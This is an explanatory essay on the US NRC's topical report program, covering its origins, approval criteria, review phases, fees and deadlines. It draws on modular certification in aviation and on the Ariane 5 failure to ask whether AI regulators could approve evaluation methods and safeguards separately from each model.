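# Topical reports and the approval of parts of a safety review before the full application

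## What a topical report is and why AI regulators might want one

A topical report is a technical document about one nuclear safety subject, such as a method for analyzing accidents or the design of a component. A company or industry group submits it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear power plants. The agency's staff review it separately from any plant's license application. If they accept it, later applicants can cite it instead of arguing the same point again. American regulators were receiving such reports by 1969 and set up a formal program for them in the 1970s.

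Suppose a company that sells reactor fuel has written a computer code to calculate how hot the fuel would get if a pipe broke and the reactor lost its cooling water. Twenty plants use that fuel, and each plant's operator has to show the regulator that the fuel would stay below a temperature limit. If the regulator's staff reviewed the code separately for each plant, they could ask the same questions about its equations and test data twenty times, and perhaps reach different answers. The company can instead submit the code and data once, in a topical report. The staff write up what they accept and within what limits, and each operator then cites the approved report and shows that its own reactor falls within those limits. The NRC's *General Information on Topical Reports* lists analytical models like this one among its examples of topical report subjects, along with component designs and performance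 tests.

### Who submits what

A license application is a company's request for permission to build or run a nuclear plant. The NRC calls the company, usually an electric utility, the applicant, and then the licensee once it holds the license. The main technical part of the application is a safety analysis report, which describes the accidents the plant might suffer and the equipment meant to prevent or contain them. Licensees also ask the NRC to amend their licenses for years afterwards, for instance when they change fuel, and those requests can cite topical reports too.

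Vendors and owners' groups write most topical reports, and applicants seldom do. A vendor designs and sells reactors, fuel or components. An owners' group is an association of licensees that run similar reactors and share the cost of common problems. The NRC calls whoever submits the report its sponsor. The NRC staff respond with a safety evaluation, a written finding on whether the report is acceptable and why. The sponsor then publishes an approved version, marked "-A", which contains the report, the staff's questions, the sponsor's answers and the safety evaluation.

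The NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2022), an internal instruction for staff, defines a topical report as one containing "generic technical or regulatory information" that bears on plant safety or licensing. To be generic, the report has to concern something that recurs from plant to plant. An older NRC web page, *Topical Reports*, therefore excluded technical reports that a company wrote to support a change at one plant.

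The NRC's stated purpose for topical reports has barely changed in more than forty years. *Topical Report Review Status* (1979) described the benefit as less time and effort for industry and the agency on subjects that recur in licensing. The NRC still requires each licensee to demonstrate that its use of a report meets the report's conditions, and the staff verify this every time. The time and effort saved therefore depend on how often later applications cite the report and how much checking each citation needs.

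### How the program began

The push for a formal system came from an audit. In June 1971, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, to look at how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, reviewed reactor applications. The AEC had received an average of 4.3 applications a year in fiscal years 1960 to 1965 and 18.3 a year from 1966 to 1971. The average time from receiving an operating license application to publishing the safety evaluation had risen from 10.5 months in fiscal 1967 to 21.3 months in fiscal 1971.

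By September 1971, four reactor manufacturers and three engineering firms had issued over 150 topical reports, and GAO found applications that cited as many as 37 of them. The AEC had no standard process for reviewing them. Its licensing staff read a topical report only as far as the application at hand required, usually wrote no summary of their conclusions, and did not formally tell the manufacturer the result.

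In one case in the audit, for example, an applicant cited 34 topical reports in the final safety analysis report it submitted in January 1970. The AEC's licensing division had written summaries of twelve of them. When the division reported to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that separately reviews reactor applications, it mentioned only three of the 34, each of which it had judged inadequate in some respect in its summaries. For two of them, the division drew on other information, including AEC research. For the third, the manufacturer's test data did not support the manufacturer's conclusions, but the division decided that the reactor could operate safely under the specifications it would impose. It cited no other research for that view. The division did not indicate in its report to the committee how far it had relied on the other 31.

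A list showed the review status of each report. GAO asked four project leaders, all reviewing reactors from the same vendor, whether they used it. One had a copy, one had seen it, and two had never heard of it.

Effort was being duplicated, and applicants were also basing safety claims on documents whose quality nobody had reliably recorded. A reviewer who opened the next application could not easily find out what a colleague had already accepted or doubted. GAO recommended a formal system in which the staff would document, for every topical report, which conclusions the evidence supported and which it did not, and management would sign off on the result. The AEC agreed in a letter of December 15, 1971, and promised to set up the system promptly.

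By July 1979 the NRC was publishing a status book for the program, with an index of about sixty organizations. They included not only Westinghouse and General Electric but also Dow Chemical, Owens Corning Fiberglass and a maker of spray nozzles. By then the agency reviewed only complete, detailed reports and turned away those that were still conceptual.

### Informal advice, standards and whole designs

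Most sponsors meet with the NRC's staff before submitting a topical report, though they don't have to. The staff hear what the sponsor plans and give preliminary feedback on scope and schedule, which the sponsor can use in the draft. These meetings don't produce a safety evaluation that a later applicant could cite. The NRC's *Governing Regulations and Requirements for Topical Reports* also allows the staff to review an unapproved topical report to decide a single licensee's request, but this does not count as general approval of the report.

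Committees or the regulator write technical standards, which anyone may follow. In its 1971 letter to GAO, the AEC said that its staff sat on 120 industry code committees and working groups, and that it had issued 18 safety guides in the past year indicating acceptable solutions to particular problems. A topical report describes one sponsor's own method, often a trade secret, and the staff's answer covers only that method. A rival fuel company with a different method would have to submit its own report. Topical reports therefore work better than standards in a field where companies use different methods and there is not yet agreement on the best one, but the regulator has to review several methods that do the same job.

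Approval of a whole reactor design is the procedure most similar to topical report approval, and it arose from the same workload. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Programmatic Information for the Licensing of Standardized Nuclear Power Plants* (1974) described how a vendor or engineering firm could have a complete plant design, or a major part of one, reviewed outside any license application. A final design approval was to remain valid for at least five years. A utility that built its plant entirely from approved designs would normally face a safety review of its site and of the interfaces, the places where one approved design has to fit another or fit the site. The staff could still review the design again if a significant safety issue emerged.

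A topical report works on the same principle as the approval of a standard design, but at a much smaller scale. It settles one subject and leaves the rest of the plant open. In 1979 the NRC expected applications for approval of standard designs to cite topical reports, just as license applications did. The difference in scale matters to anyone thinking of copying the arrangement, because a regulator can approve a single calculation method without deciding on the machine it will be applied to.

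### The question for AI

A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose AI model that could have dangerous capabilities, which is roughly how *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses the word "frontier". An evaluation method is a specified procedure for measuring a capability or tendency of such a model, including the tasks, the way testers prompt the model, the scoring and the statistics. A safeguard is a measure that reduces harm from a model, such as a filter against misuse, limits on who gets access, or monitoring of how people use it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It serves roughly the same purpose as the safety analysis report in a nuclear application.

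Suppose a developer releases several frontier models in a year. It tests whether each one could help with biological weapons, using largely the same method, and puts largely the same misuse filter in front of each. A regulator that reviewed every safety case from the beginning would examine the test and the filter again with every release. Could it instead approve the method and the filter once, in writing and with stated limits, and then review the next model only for whether the approval still applies and for what is new?

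Such an approval covers only the method. When the NRC's staff accept a fuel code, they accept a way of calculating temperatures, and each plant must still use it to show that its temperatures stay below the limit. Likewise, a regulator that approved an evaluation method would be agreeing that the method measures what the developer claims it measures, for models of a certain kind. The regulator would still have to judge whether a given model's score is acceptable.

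Topical reports also get much of their value from the licensing requirement. A utility wants its vendor's code approved because it needs the NRC's permission to build a plant or make certain changes to it. The AI version would matter most under a law that required a regulator's approval before a frontier model's release, because a faster review would let the developer release the model sooner. Under a law that only required developers to file a safety case or answer questions about it, an approved method could still shorten the safety case and give the regulator a firmer basis for its questions, but developers would have much less reason to pay for the approval.

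It isn't obvious who would sponsor an AI topical report. In the nuclear case, one vendor serves many utilities, and the saving comes from spreading one review across all of them. In the AI case just described, a single developer writes the method and uses it on its own successive models. That would have counted against the report under the NRC's older web page, which said that a report one licensee meant to use at several of its own sites did not generally qualify. Under the current, looser wording, a report can qualify if it serves several licensees, several requests, or both, so one developer with many releases could qualify. A method that several developers shared, or that an outside testing organization offered to all of them, would be closer to what the NRC had in mind and would spread one review across more developers.

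Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and sorted them into four areas, including domestic safety regulation. The best-known proposals drawn from that history are an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project. Critics of these proposals object that AI is too unlike nuclear technology, because it has uses across the whole economy, is digital and hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it supplies concepts, warnings and a wider sense of what is politically possible.

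That defense is of limited help here. Adopting topical reports would mean copying a working procedure, and Hatz grants that direct transfer of a policy requires a closer likeness than those looser uses do. The same subject must come back from one review to the next, and a finding about it must stay true in between, though a language model need not resemble a reactor. The first condition looks plausible for any developer that reuses its tests and filters. The second is harder to meet. The Atomic Energy Commission expected a standard reactor design, once approved, to stay static for a relatively long time, and hot metal and water obey the same physics in every plant that uses a given fuel code. A new AI model may respond to an old test in ways that its predecessor did not, and a regulator would need evidence on that point before it could approve one test for both.

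## Choosing what can be approved on its own

A regulator can approve part of a safety review separately only if its staff can evaluate that part without knowing which plant will use it. For example, the staff can judge the accuracy of a fuel code by comparing its results with test data. They can't judge an evacuation plan until they know the site, because the plan's adequacy depends on the roads and towns nearby.

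### The NRC's criteria

The NRC applies three criteria to topical reports. A report should cover a specific subject that needs a safety evaluation and that the staff can evaluate independently of any license application. It should be useful to several licensees, in several requests, or both. It should help the staff review the applications that cite it more efficiently.

Approving a topical report once may not save much review work, even if many plants use it. Twenty plants might all need an analysis of the same accident, but if their piping differed enough, the staff would have to redo most of the work for each one.

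The staff can make exceptions, above all to the requirement of repeated use, if they find that doing so is in the public interest. The sponsor must make its case in writing before it submits the report. It might argue that the report would help resolve a safety issue, introduce a technology that improves safety or makes plants easier to run, or save the industry a lot of money. The staff must also judge whether the review justifies taking people away from other work, such as licensing decisions, so the answer could depend on how busy the agency is.

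Companies planning a new kind of reactor may have no second plant planned, but they do have materials and methods that no regulator has assessed before. The NRC's web guidance for these companies, *Pre-Application Topical Reports*, does not require a topical report to be used more than once. The report must still be complete and detailed, and it must cover a specific safety subject that the staff can evaluate independently. Settling a single critical technical issue early is expected to improve efficiency. Examples include the qualification of new materials and the method for choosing the instrument readings at which safety systems act.

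If the later application meets all the limitations and conditions in the approval, the staff do not review the subject again. An applicant can also cite a report that the staff are still reviewing, but the NRC has to approve that report before it issues the license.

For a first-of-a-kind reactor, the benefit of early review is mostly timing. A developer that learns early that the staff doubt its new alloy can choose another one. If it learns this halfway through a license review, it might have to redesign equipment already planned around the alloy.

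### When separate approval pays

For everyone else, the case for separate approval depends on how many applications will use it. Let R be the staff hours needed for the generic review, F the hours needed to review the same subject inside one application, and v the hours needed to check one citation of the approved report. Let q be the share of uses that fall outside the scope of applicability, which is the range of designs, models or operating conditions for which the approval holds.

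Reviewing the subject separately in each of n applications costs nF. With a generic review, the staff spend R once and v on every citation, and they still spend F on each use that turns out to be outside the scope. The total is R + nv + nqF. Separate approval is therefore cheaper when

n > R / (F(1 − q) − v)

Suppose, for illustration, that R is 3,000 hours, F is 2,000 and v is 200. If every use falls within scope, the threshold is 3,000 / 1,800, or about 1.7, so separate approval saves time from the second use. If half the uses fall outside scope, the threshold is 3,000 / 800, or 3.75, so it saves time from the fourth. The table shows how the threshold changes with the hours spent checking and the share of uses outside scope, keeping R and F the same.

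| Hours to check one citation (v) | No uses outside scope | A quarter outside | Half outside | Four fifths outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd use | 3rd use | 4th use | 16th use |
| 600 | 3rd use | 4th use | 8th use | Never |
| 1,000 | 4th use | 7th use | Never | Never |

The generic review (R) takes more hours than any other single item, but the time spent checking each plant (v) can matter as much. When half the uses fall outside scope, doubling R from 3,000 to 6,000 hours moves the break-even point from the fourth use to the eighth, and so does raising v from 200 to 600 hours. An approval that leaves reviewers with a lot to check at each plant can therefore lose money however often applicants cite it.

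Widening a topical report's scope can lower q, but justifying the wider scope usually takes more test data and review time, which raises R. The NRC's stated policy is to avoid unnecessary restrictions on scope. However, a wider scope does little good if it only adds plants that nobody intends to build.

The formula also counts all hours equally, regardless of who pays for them. The NRC normally charges the sponsor the full cost of reviewing a topical report, while much of the saving goes to the utilities that cite it later. A fuel vendor can recover its money through fuel sales, but an outside group with a good method and no product to sell would find that harder.

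If an applicant expects to use a topical report only once, leaving the subject in the application takes fewer hours, so a separate report makes sense only if the early answer is worth the extra time. An AI developer with several releases a year would reach a fourth use quickly, but it could not know beforehand how many of its future models the approval would cover.

### Approving a part on assumptions about the rest

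The calculation is only worth doing if reviewers can judge the part separately. Aviation engineers worked on that problem around 2000, when aircraft makers were changing how they arranged onboard computers. Traditionally, each function, such as the autopilot, had run on its own computer. This kept faults from spreading between functions and let engineers argue the safety of each more or less independently. The newer arrangement, integrated modular avionics, saved hardware by running several functions on shared computers, but a change to one program could now raise questions about the safety of every program that ran beside it.

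In *Modular Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2001) rejected the most ambitious form of separate approval, in which a regulator would certify a component by itself, certify the rest of the aircraft by itself, and then combine the two results. His example was the tires of the supersonic airliner Concorde. In normal operation, tires carry an aircraft's weight on the runway and give off heat after they retract into the body. A tire specification can cover these known effects. But a disintegrating tire on Concorde could penetrate the fuel tanks in the wing. That danger might not exist on another aircraft, so the regulator has to examine the tires on the particular aircraft to find out.

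Rushby's alternative is much narrower. It concerns programs that share computers on a known aircraft, such as one that controls an engine and another that controls the thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. Engineers certify each program for that aircraft using assumptions about what the other will do. Someone must then show that both programs behave as assumed. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because each program's behavior is guaranteed as long as the assumptions about the other hold.

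The reasoning can be circular. Suppose the engine program sends correct data whenever the reverser program does, and vice versa. Both statements could be true even if both programs sent bad data from the start. Rushby acknowledges this danger and points to a logical rule for avoiding it that Kenneth McMillan published in 1999. Engineers usually avoid it by showing that both programs start correctly, and that correct behavior by each up to one moment ensures correct behavior by the other at the next.

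Even a sound argument of this kind covers only working programs. A safety approval also has to cover failures, so Rushby separates normal guarantees from abnormal ones, which describe how a component behaves after a failure. The reverser program may normally rely on sensor data from the engine program, but it should check that the data are recent and undamaged, and do something safe if they aren't. It may still need some minimal assumption, such as that the engine program never completely loses control of the engine. That assumption adds fairly little work, because regulators would insist on it anyway.

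Failures could also make each other worse. The engine program might fall back to a weaker guarantee, forcing the reverser program to do the same, which would then degrade the engine program further. To rule this out, Rushby ranks faults and guarantees by severity. A component with faults at one level must deliver a guarantee at that level or better, provided its neighbors do too.

Programs can't be approved separately if a failed one can overwrite its neighbor's memory or use up the processor time its neighbor needs. Engineers call protection against this partitioning, and something outside the programs has to provide it. In the systems that Rushby discusses, the data network connecting the computers provides it, and the regulator has to certify the network for that purpose. With partitioning, a faulty program can harm the others only by sending wrong data or doing its own job badly, and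 engineers can write assumptions about both.

### Dividing the safety argument

The same idea applies to the safety case, the written argument a regulator reads. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Tim Kelly (2001) proposed dividing it into modules. Each module must state the claims it supports, the evidence for them, the context in which they hold, and any claims it leaves for other modules to support.

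To combine two modules, an engineer first checks whether one supports a claim that the other left open. The engineer then checks that their evidence and context agree and that every cross-reference leads to something that exists, and records the match in a contract. If a supplier later replaces one module, the others can stay as they are, provided the new one meets the same contract.

Checking that evidence and context agree is the hard part. One module may treat two pieces of equipment as independent, while the system model in another shows that they depend on each other. Kelly also gives a simpler example, in which one argument holds from 10 to 20°C and another from 20 to 30°C. Each may be sound, but both hold only at 20°C, which covers almost no real operating conditions. He advises engineers to keep such restrictions as loose as the evidence permits. Similarly, a power adaptor that works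 from 110 to 250 volts is useful in more countries than one built for a single supply. In the break-even formula, needlessly narrow assumptions raise q.

Kelly also recommends specifying the result a module needs from its neighbors, such as protection of its memory, but not how they achieve it. A supplier could then change the mechanism without changing the arguments that depend on that result.

He tests the arrangement on a system with two applications, A and B, and a separate module about how they interact. If a developer rewrites A but still meets the contract, only the argument for A needs revision. If A now interacts with B differently, the interaction module also needs review, but the argument for B still holds if it receives the same assurances. If someone changes how the whole system manages memory, every module may need another review because new kinds of accidental interaction become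 possible. A regulator deciding what to approve separately would want to know which of these changes is likely, because an approval that depends on shared infrastructure holds only while that infrastructure keeps providing the same protection.

Kelly proposes settling some arguments once, for all configurations, including the argument that applications cannot interfere with one another by accident. He leaves the safety of each application and the intended interactions between applications for review in each configuration. ENV 50129, a European railway safety standard that he cites, also distinguishes intended from unintended interactions. Engineers mean some components to communicate, while others affect each other through a fault, such as electromagnetic interference. The standard also covers faults that travel along an intended connection. Kelly's example is a failed processor that floods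 a shared data line with meaningless messages. A reviewer who checked only that unconnected parts stayed separate would miss this kind of fault.

### The objection that safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, has long argued that engineers cannot establish safety one component at a time. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes the statement in her book *Engineering a Safer World* that "safety is a system property, not a component property". She reasons that accidents rarely come from the failure of a single part, but from several events together and from interactions that nobody intended. In *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she told MIT News that aerospace engineers began the tradition behind this view in the 1950s while building intercontinental missiles.

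On this view, a component can fully meet its specification and still contribute to an accident, because the specification was wrong for the system around it. Testing the component more thoroughly against that specification would not help.

Leveson's argument rules out approving a component as safe without saying where and how it will be used. It also rules out concluding that the whole is safe because the regulator has approved every part. Concorde's tires, for example, were dangerous because of the position of the fuel tanks, which a tire supplier had no reason to list among its assumptions.

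The objection has much less force against an approval that makes a smaller claim, such as that a fuel code predicts temperatures well enough under stated conditions. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on which plant is chosen. The code also isn't a physical part of the reactor, so it can't break and damage other equipment. It can still do harm if an engineer enters the wrong data or passes its results to another code that makes conflicting assumptions, so the staff reviewing the plant have to check for both errors. The objection is stronger against component designs than calculation methods, because a component can affect a plant in ways that nobody listed.

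Kelly calls it a misconception that a modular safety case cannot deal with the behavior of the whole system. His answer is to add modules for combined effects and interactions. That is right, but somebody still has to think of the interactions before writing modules about them. Kelly accepts that how far engineers can reason about parts separately depends heavily on how well the system keeps them apart. Rushby likewise says that his method becomes impractical when components have strong or complex dependencies.

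*Making embedded software reuse practical and safe* (Leveson, 2004) noted that reusing application software had sometimes led to accidents, then proposed requirements for reusing it safely, with a real spacecraft as the test case. Leveson and the advocates of modular approval disagree mainly about how much engineers can settle before they see the whole system, and less about whether they may reuse a part.

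A regulator could use that disagreement to sort candidates for separate approval. The best candidates make a narrow claim that rests on a few assumptions about the surrounding system, each of which an applicant can check. AI safeguards will differ a good deal in how well they meet this standard, since a filter that runs as a separate program is easier to isolate than refusal behavior trained into the model.

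### How aviation records the assumptions

In December 2004 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published *Reusable Software Components*, an advisory circular on software that a supplier might sell for use in many aircraft systems, such as operating systems and communication protocols. Until then the FAA had no procedure for transferring accepted software data directly from one project or company to another. The circular, which the FAA lists as active, describes one acceptable way to do this but is not mandatory.

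Aircraft software must meet a set of objectives in the industry standard DO-178B. The supplier of a reusable component states, for each applicable objective, whether it claims full, partial or no credit. It also records its assumptions, its evidence and the work left for the integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system. For example, the supplier might assume that the integrator will use the same compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor. If the integrator changes the compiler, the integrator gets no credit for the objectives that depended on that assumption.

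Under the FAA's rules, a supplier can claim only partial credit for an objective if the integrator still has to do anything to meet it, even if the supplier has specified exactly what. The supplier also has to analyze how the component could harm the system around it, such as by delivering data late. The integrator checks that the assumptions hold and finishes the remaining work. That usually includes testing the timing, the memory use and the combination of software and hardware, which nobody can do properly until the computer and the other programs are known.

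The FAA issues an acceptance letter for a component only after it has certified or authorized a product that contains the component. The letter records the assumptions, any problems, and the extra work that the first integrator did. In a later project, the FAA does not need to review the component's data again if the component is unchanged, its use stays within the limitations in the letter, and no new concern arises about safety, installation, operation, function or performance. The letter must also emphasize that acceptance in one project is not approval in another.

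The NRC's staff, by contrast, can approve a topical report before any plant has used it. The FAA first sees the component working inside at least one complete product, which gives it more protection against interactions that nobody predicted. This order also means that the first customer does extra work that benefits later customers, and the circular warns that the first project will probably need more resources. Four months after the circular's publication, Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that companies were still weighing the cost of adopting the method against uncertain benefits.

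Even this is less than a full approval of parts. In a later set of slides, *Compositional Certification*, Rushby said he knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed establishing a system's safety from separate findings about its components. He described the FAA's circular as a weak mechanism. He said that regulators dealt with interactions by looking at the whole system and inside every component, and that the FAA certified only airplanes, engines and propellers. That engines and propellers are on this list suggests that regulators will certify large physical parts separately, at least where long experience has shown how those parts affect an aircraft.

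### Reused software on Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into the launch sequence on its first flight. The fault began in a guidance unit almost identical to one that was working well on the older Ariane 4. The engineers relied on the unit's earlier record much as an applicant relies on an approved report, although no regulator had given the unit a general approval.

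The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a function that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this, but the project kept the function so that the two rockets would have common software.

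The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, which Ariane 5 built up five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value that fits in the 16-bit format the software was converting it to. The unit's processor shut down, as the specification required after any such error. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to correct a deviation that had not happened.

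The engineers had found seven variables at risk of this kind of conversion error. They protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a wide margin would keep the values small. That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. But they did not record the reason in the software, and the project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The board concluded that the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody had meant to hide it.

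In Rushby's terms, the unit guaranteed correct guidance data on the assumption that horizontal velocity stayed below a certain limit during the first 40 seconds. Had the supplier written that limit down, an engineer could have compared it with the planned trajectory and found the problem. The board likewise wanted a declaration of limitations to be mandatory for every device on which a mission depends, and it told the project to look for unstated assumptions in all its flight software. Kelly also uses Ariane 5 to show what can happen when engineers reuse a component without declaring its context.

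A declared velocity limit would have dealt with only one of the bad assumptions. The designers had also planned for random hardware faults, and the second, identical unit that protects well against those could not protect against a software mistake that both units shared. An approval that covered only normal operation would have missed this problem, which is why Rushby requires separate guarantees for failures.

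Tests of the whole control system could also have caught the error. The project's engineers had planned to include the real guidance units in those simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use a software model of the units instead. One of their several technical reasons was that the units should count as fully qualified by their own tests. The board accepted the arguments as technically valid, but it saw a definite risk in assuming that separate qualification, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated such critical equipment for the new rocket. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software in a simulation with Ariane 5's actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

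## Taking a topical report through NRC review

Technical staff review topical reports under the NRC's 2022 instruction LIC-500, *Topical Report Process*. The current version, Revision 9, is due for recertification in January 2027. The NRC's *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps*, a staff instruction from August 2026, still lists LIC-500 as the guidance for planning these reviews. LIC-500 divides the work into seven phases, and a project manager keeps the schedule throughout.

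### Submission, planning and the completeness check

In Phase 1, the sponsor submits the report. The NRC's *Topical Report Submittal Procedure* recommends holding the optional early meeting with the staff three to six months before submission. The sponsor should send its material at least 15 working days before the meeting, or 30 days before if it wants the meeting closed to protect trade secrets. At the meeting, the sponsor explains its approach and main assumptions and points out any departures from current practice. Phase 1 ends when the report goes on the docket, the NRC's official file.

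In Phase 2 the project manager and the heads of the technical branches plan the work. They choose the specialists, estimate the hours each branch will need and consider whether to hire contractors. They also compare the report with the staff's other work and may drop or postpone planned work to make room for something more urgent, so a topical report can be moved ahead or delayed.

Phase 3 is a completeness check, in which the reviewers decide whether the report contains enough information for a detailed review. In a standard review, they have 60 days from the date of the sponsor's letter. They can accept the report, refuse it, or let the sponsor supply what is missing. The project manager then sends the sponsor a form with either the schedule and estimated resources or the reasons for refusal. If the schedule or estimate later changes significantly, for example by a quarter or more, the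 project manager must contact the sponsor again.

### A draft with holes in it

The detailed review starts in Phase 4, and the reviewers begin writing the safety evaluation before they have all the information they need. LIC-500 calls this early version a draft "with holes". For example, reviewers of a fuel code might write that its predictions match the test data at low pressure, but find that the sponsor has supplied no tests at high pressure. They would leave a hole there and write a formal question to fill it, which the NRC calls a request for additional information. The sponsor could answer with more data or drop the claim about high pressure.

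Working this way ties each question to a finding the staff must make, which should discourage reviewers from asking about merely interesting things. The staff also use the draft to track each open issue and the sponsor's attempts to close it. They keep the draft internal at this stage.

The sponsor answers the staff's questions by an agreed date, in a signed letter that repeats each question word for word. If an answer requires a change to the report, the sponsor should attach the marked-up pages. The staff can also use quicker methods, such as a conference call, a public meeting or an audit of the sponsor's detailed calculations.

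The staff can't base a conclusion on information until the sponsor has put it on the docket, however they obtained it. If a reviewer wants to rely on a calculation seen during an audit, the sponsor has to submit it formally. This rule addresses the poor record-keeping that GAO found in 1971. It also slows the review a little, because the sponsor still has to put an informal answer in a letter, even if it settles the matter.

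### From the draft to the approved version

In Phase 5 the staff fill the remaining gaps in the draft, which must state the scope of applicability and any limitations and conditions. They then send it to the sponsor, but ask only whether they have marked the sponsor's trade secrets correctly. The sponsor should already have heard about any limitations through regular contact with the reviewers, so this is a poor time to start contesting them.

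The sponsor submits a complete version of the report and a public version with trade secrets removed, and it must justify each removal. It can't withhold a whole page because a few numbers on it are sensitive, and the staff may reject a request to do so. The staff send their questions securely even when they believe the questions contain no secrets, in case they have missed one, and later publish a redacted version. The approved report also comes in two versions, marked "-P-A" and "-NP-A" for proprietary and nonproprietary. The public can therefore read what the NRC approved and under what conditions, but perhaps not all the data behind it.

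The NRC's lawyers must review a safety evaluation before the staff issue it if the topical report concerns new, small modular, advanced or micro reactors, or if an applicant has written that it plans to cite the report within 18 months. For most other reports, the project manager can skip this step. The sign-off sheet is then marked "NOT REVIEWED", and the lawyers review the evaluation only after the staff have accepted the first application that cites the report.

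The staff issue the final safety evaluation in Phase 6. The lawyers must also decide then whether it counts as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress examine new federal rules. If it does, the White House budget office decides whether the rule is major. A major rule generally can't take effect until at least 60 days after Congress receives notice of it. This delay is unrelated to the engineering and seldom affects NRC rules.

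In Phase 7 the sponsor assembles the approved version. LIC-500 gives the sponsor three to six months, while the NRC's public summary gives 60 days or another agreed period. The staff then compare the document with what they reviewed, checking that it includes the promised changes and that nothing technical has changed since. Applicants can cite the report as approved only after the staff confirm this in writing. The check is needed because the sponsor, not the NRC, produces the document that everyone will later use.

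### Four routes and their times

Few reports need all of this effort. LIC-500 offers four routes, and the NRC chooses among them based mainly on how complex the subject is and how much of it the staff have reviewed before.

| Route | Suitable for | Completeness check | Questions expected | Nominal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A complex report, new or revised | Yes, and the sponsor may get a chance to add material | Yes | 2 years |
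| Compressed | A simpler report, new or revised | Yes, but the staff either accept or refuse | A few minor ones | 1 year |
| Uncomplicated | A minor revision | No | None | 6 to 12 months |
| Confirmation | A subject that an existing safety evaluation already covers | No | None | 3 to 6 months |

A report that passes from one vendor to another with no other change is a typical case for confirmation. The two shortest routes omit the completeness check because the staff accept the report for review when they agree to use either route.

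The sponsor can propose a route at the early meeting and justify it when submitting the report, but the NRC decides. A sponsor with a simple subject and a finished report has good reason to ask for the compressed route. A sponsor less sure that its report is complete may be better off with a standard review, because a compressed review leaves no time to add missing material and the staff would have to refuse an incomplete report. A sponsor with a new method on a difficult subject has little choice but a standard review, since the staff will almost certainly have detailed questions.

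The NRC has also had an 18-month milestone for some topical reports since May 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, ordering the agency to set fixed deadlines for its reviews and cap its fees. The 18 months run from the end of the completeness check to the final safety evaluation. A report that used all the available time would also need about two months to pass the completeness check and, after the final evaluation, three to six months to become an approved version. The total of 23 to 26 months is close to the two years that LIC-500 already allowed for a standard review.

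Two years is a modest delay for a fuel code that plants may use for decades. It would be a much bigger problem for an AI developer that releases several models a year, because by the time the regulator approved a method, the developer would want to use it on models that did not exist when the review began.

### Fees, and who gets a deadline

The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the standard rate that sponsors pay at $337 per hour of staff time. Developers of advanced reactors pay $154 an hour for qualifying work, including some done before they apply for a license, because Congress excluded most of the agency's overhead from their rate. The 3,000-hour review used as an example earlier would cost about $1.01 million at the standard rate and $462,000 at the lower one. Contractors' charges are generally extra.

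A sponsor can ask for an exemption from the review fee. If the NRC grants one, other licensees pay for the review through their annual fees. This suits a report that will benefit companies across the industry, although the NRC decides each request individually.

The 18-month milestone applies only to reports from companies that already hold a license or have an application under review. It excludes reports from vendors and owners' groups, the usual sponsors, and from companies that have yet to apply, so it doesn't cover most of the reviews the program exists to handle. A report that supports a license application already under review falls under the milestone for that application, which is also 18 months for a new reactor.

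The fee caps that began on October 1, 2026 have the same gap. The NRC has set a maximum charge for each type of request from a licensee or applicant, and its staff can set a lower one after seeing the application. They can raise the cap only for what the rule calls applicant failure, meaning something within a diligent applicant's control that causes substantial delay or extra work. If the review costs more than the cap for any other reason, neither the applicant nor other licensees pay the difference.

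Some public commenters asked the NRC to extend the caps to topical reports from vendors and from companies preparing to apply. The agency refused because the law on which it modeled the caps refers to activities "requested by a licensee or applicant". It also argued that voluntary early work benefits from flexibility. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, doubted that the caps would make reviews more efficient. Other commenters feared that staff would become reluctant to take on work that might exceed a cap, but the NRC denied this would happen.

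These rules could push vendors' reports down the queue when staff are scarce. The NRC must report certain delays when it misses a milestone on a licensee's request, and it loses income when it exceeds a cap. Neither happens if it postpones a vendor's topical report, and the vendor keeps paying by the hour. The NRC says it will still give vendors estimates of time and cost and hold its staff to them through performance reviews, but this puts less pressure on the agency, and vendors can't do much to enforce it.

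### The advisory committee's narrower role

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel, can choose to review a topical report together with the staff's draft evaluation. If it does, the project manager adds the committee's meetings to the schedule, and the staff consider its comments before issuing the final evaluation. The committee is independent of the staff and reports directly to the Commission, which heads the NRC, so its review gives the sponsor's method a second examination by people who had no part in the first.

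Executive Order 14300 cut the committee's functions to the minimum that the law requires and told it to concentrate on issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy", according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The NRC says the committee began working this way in June 2025.

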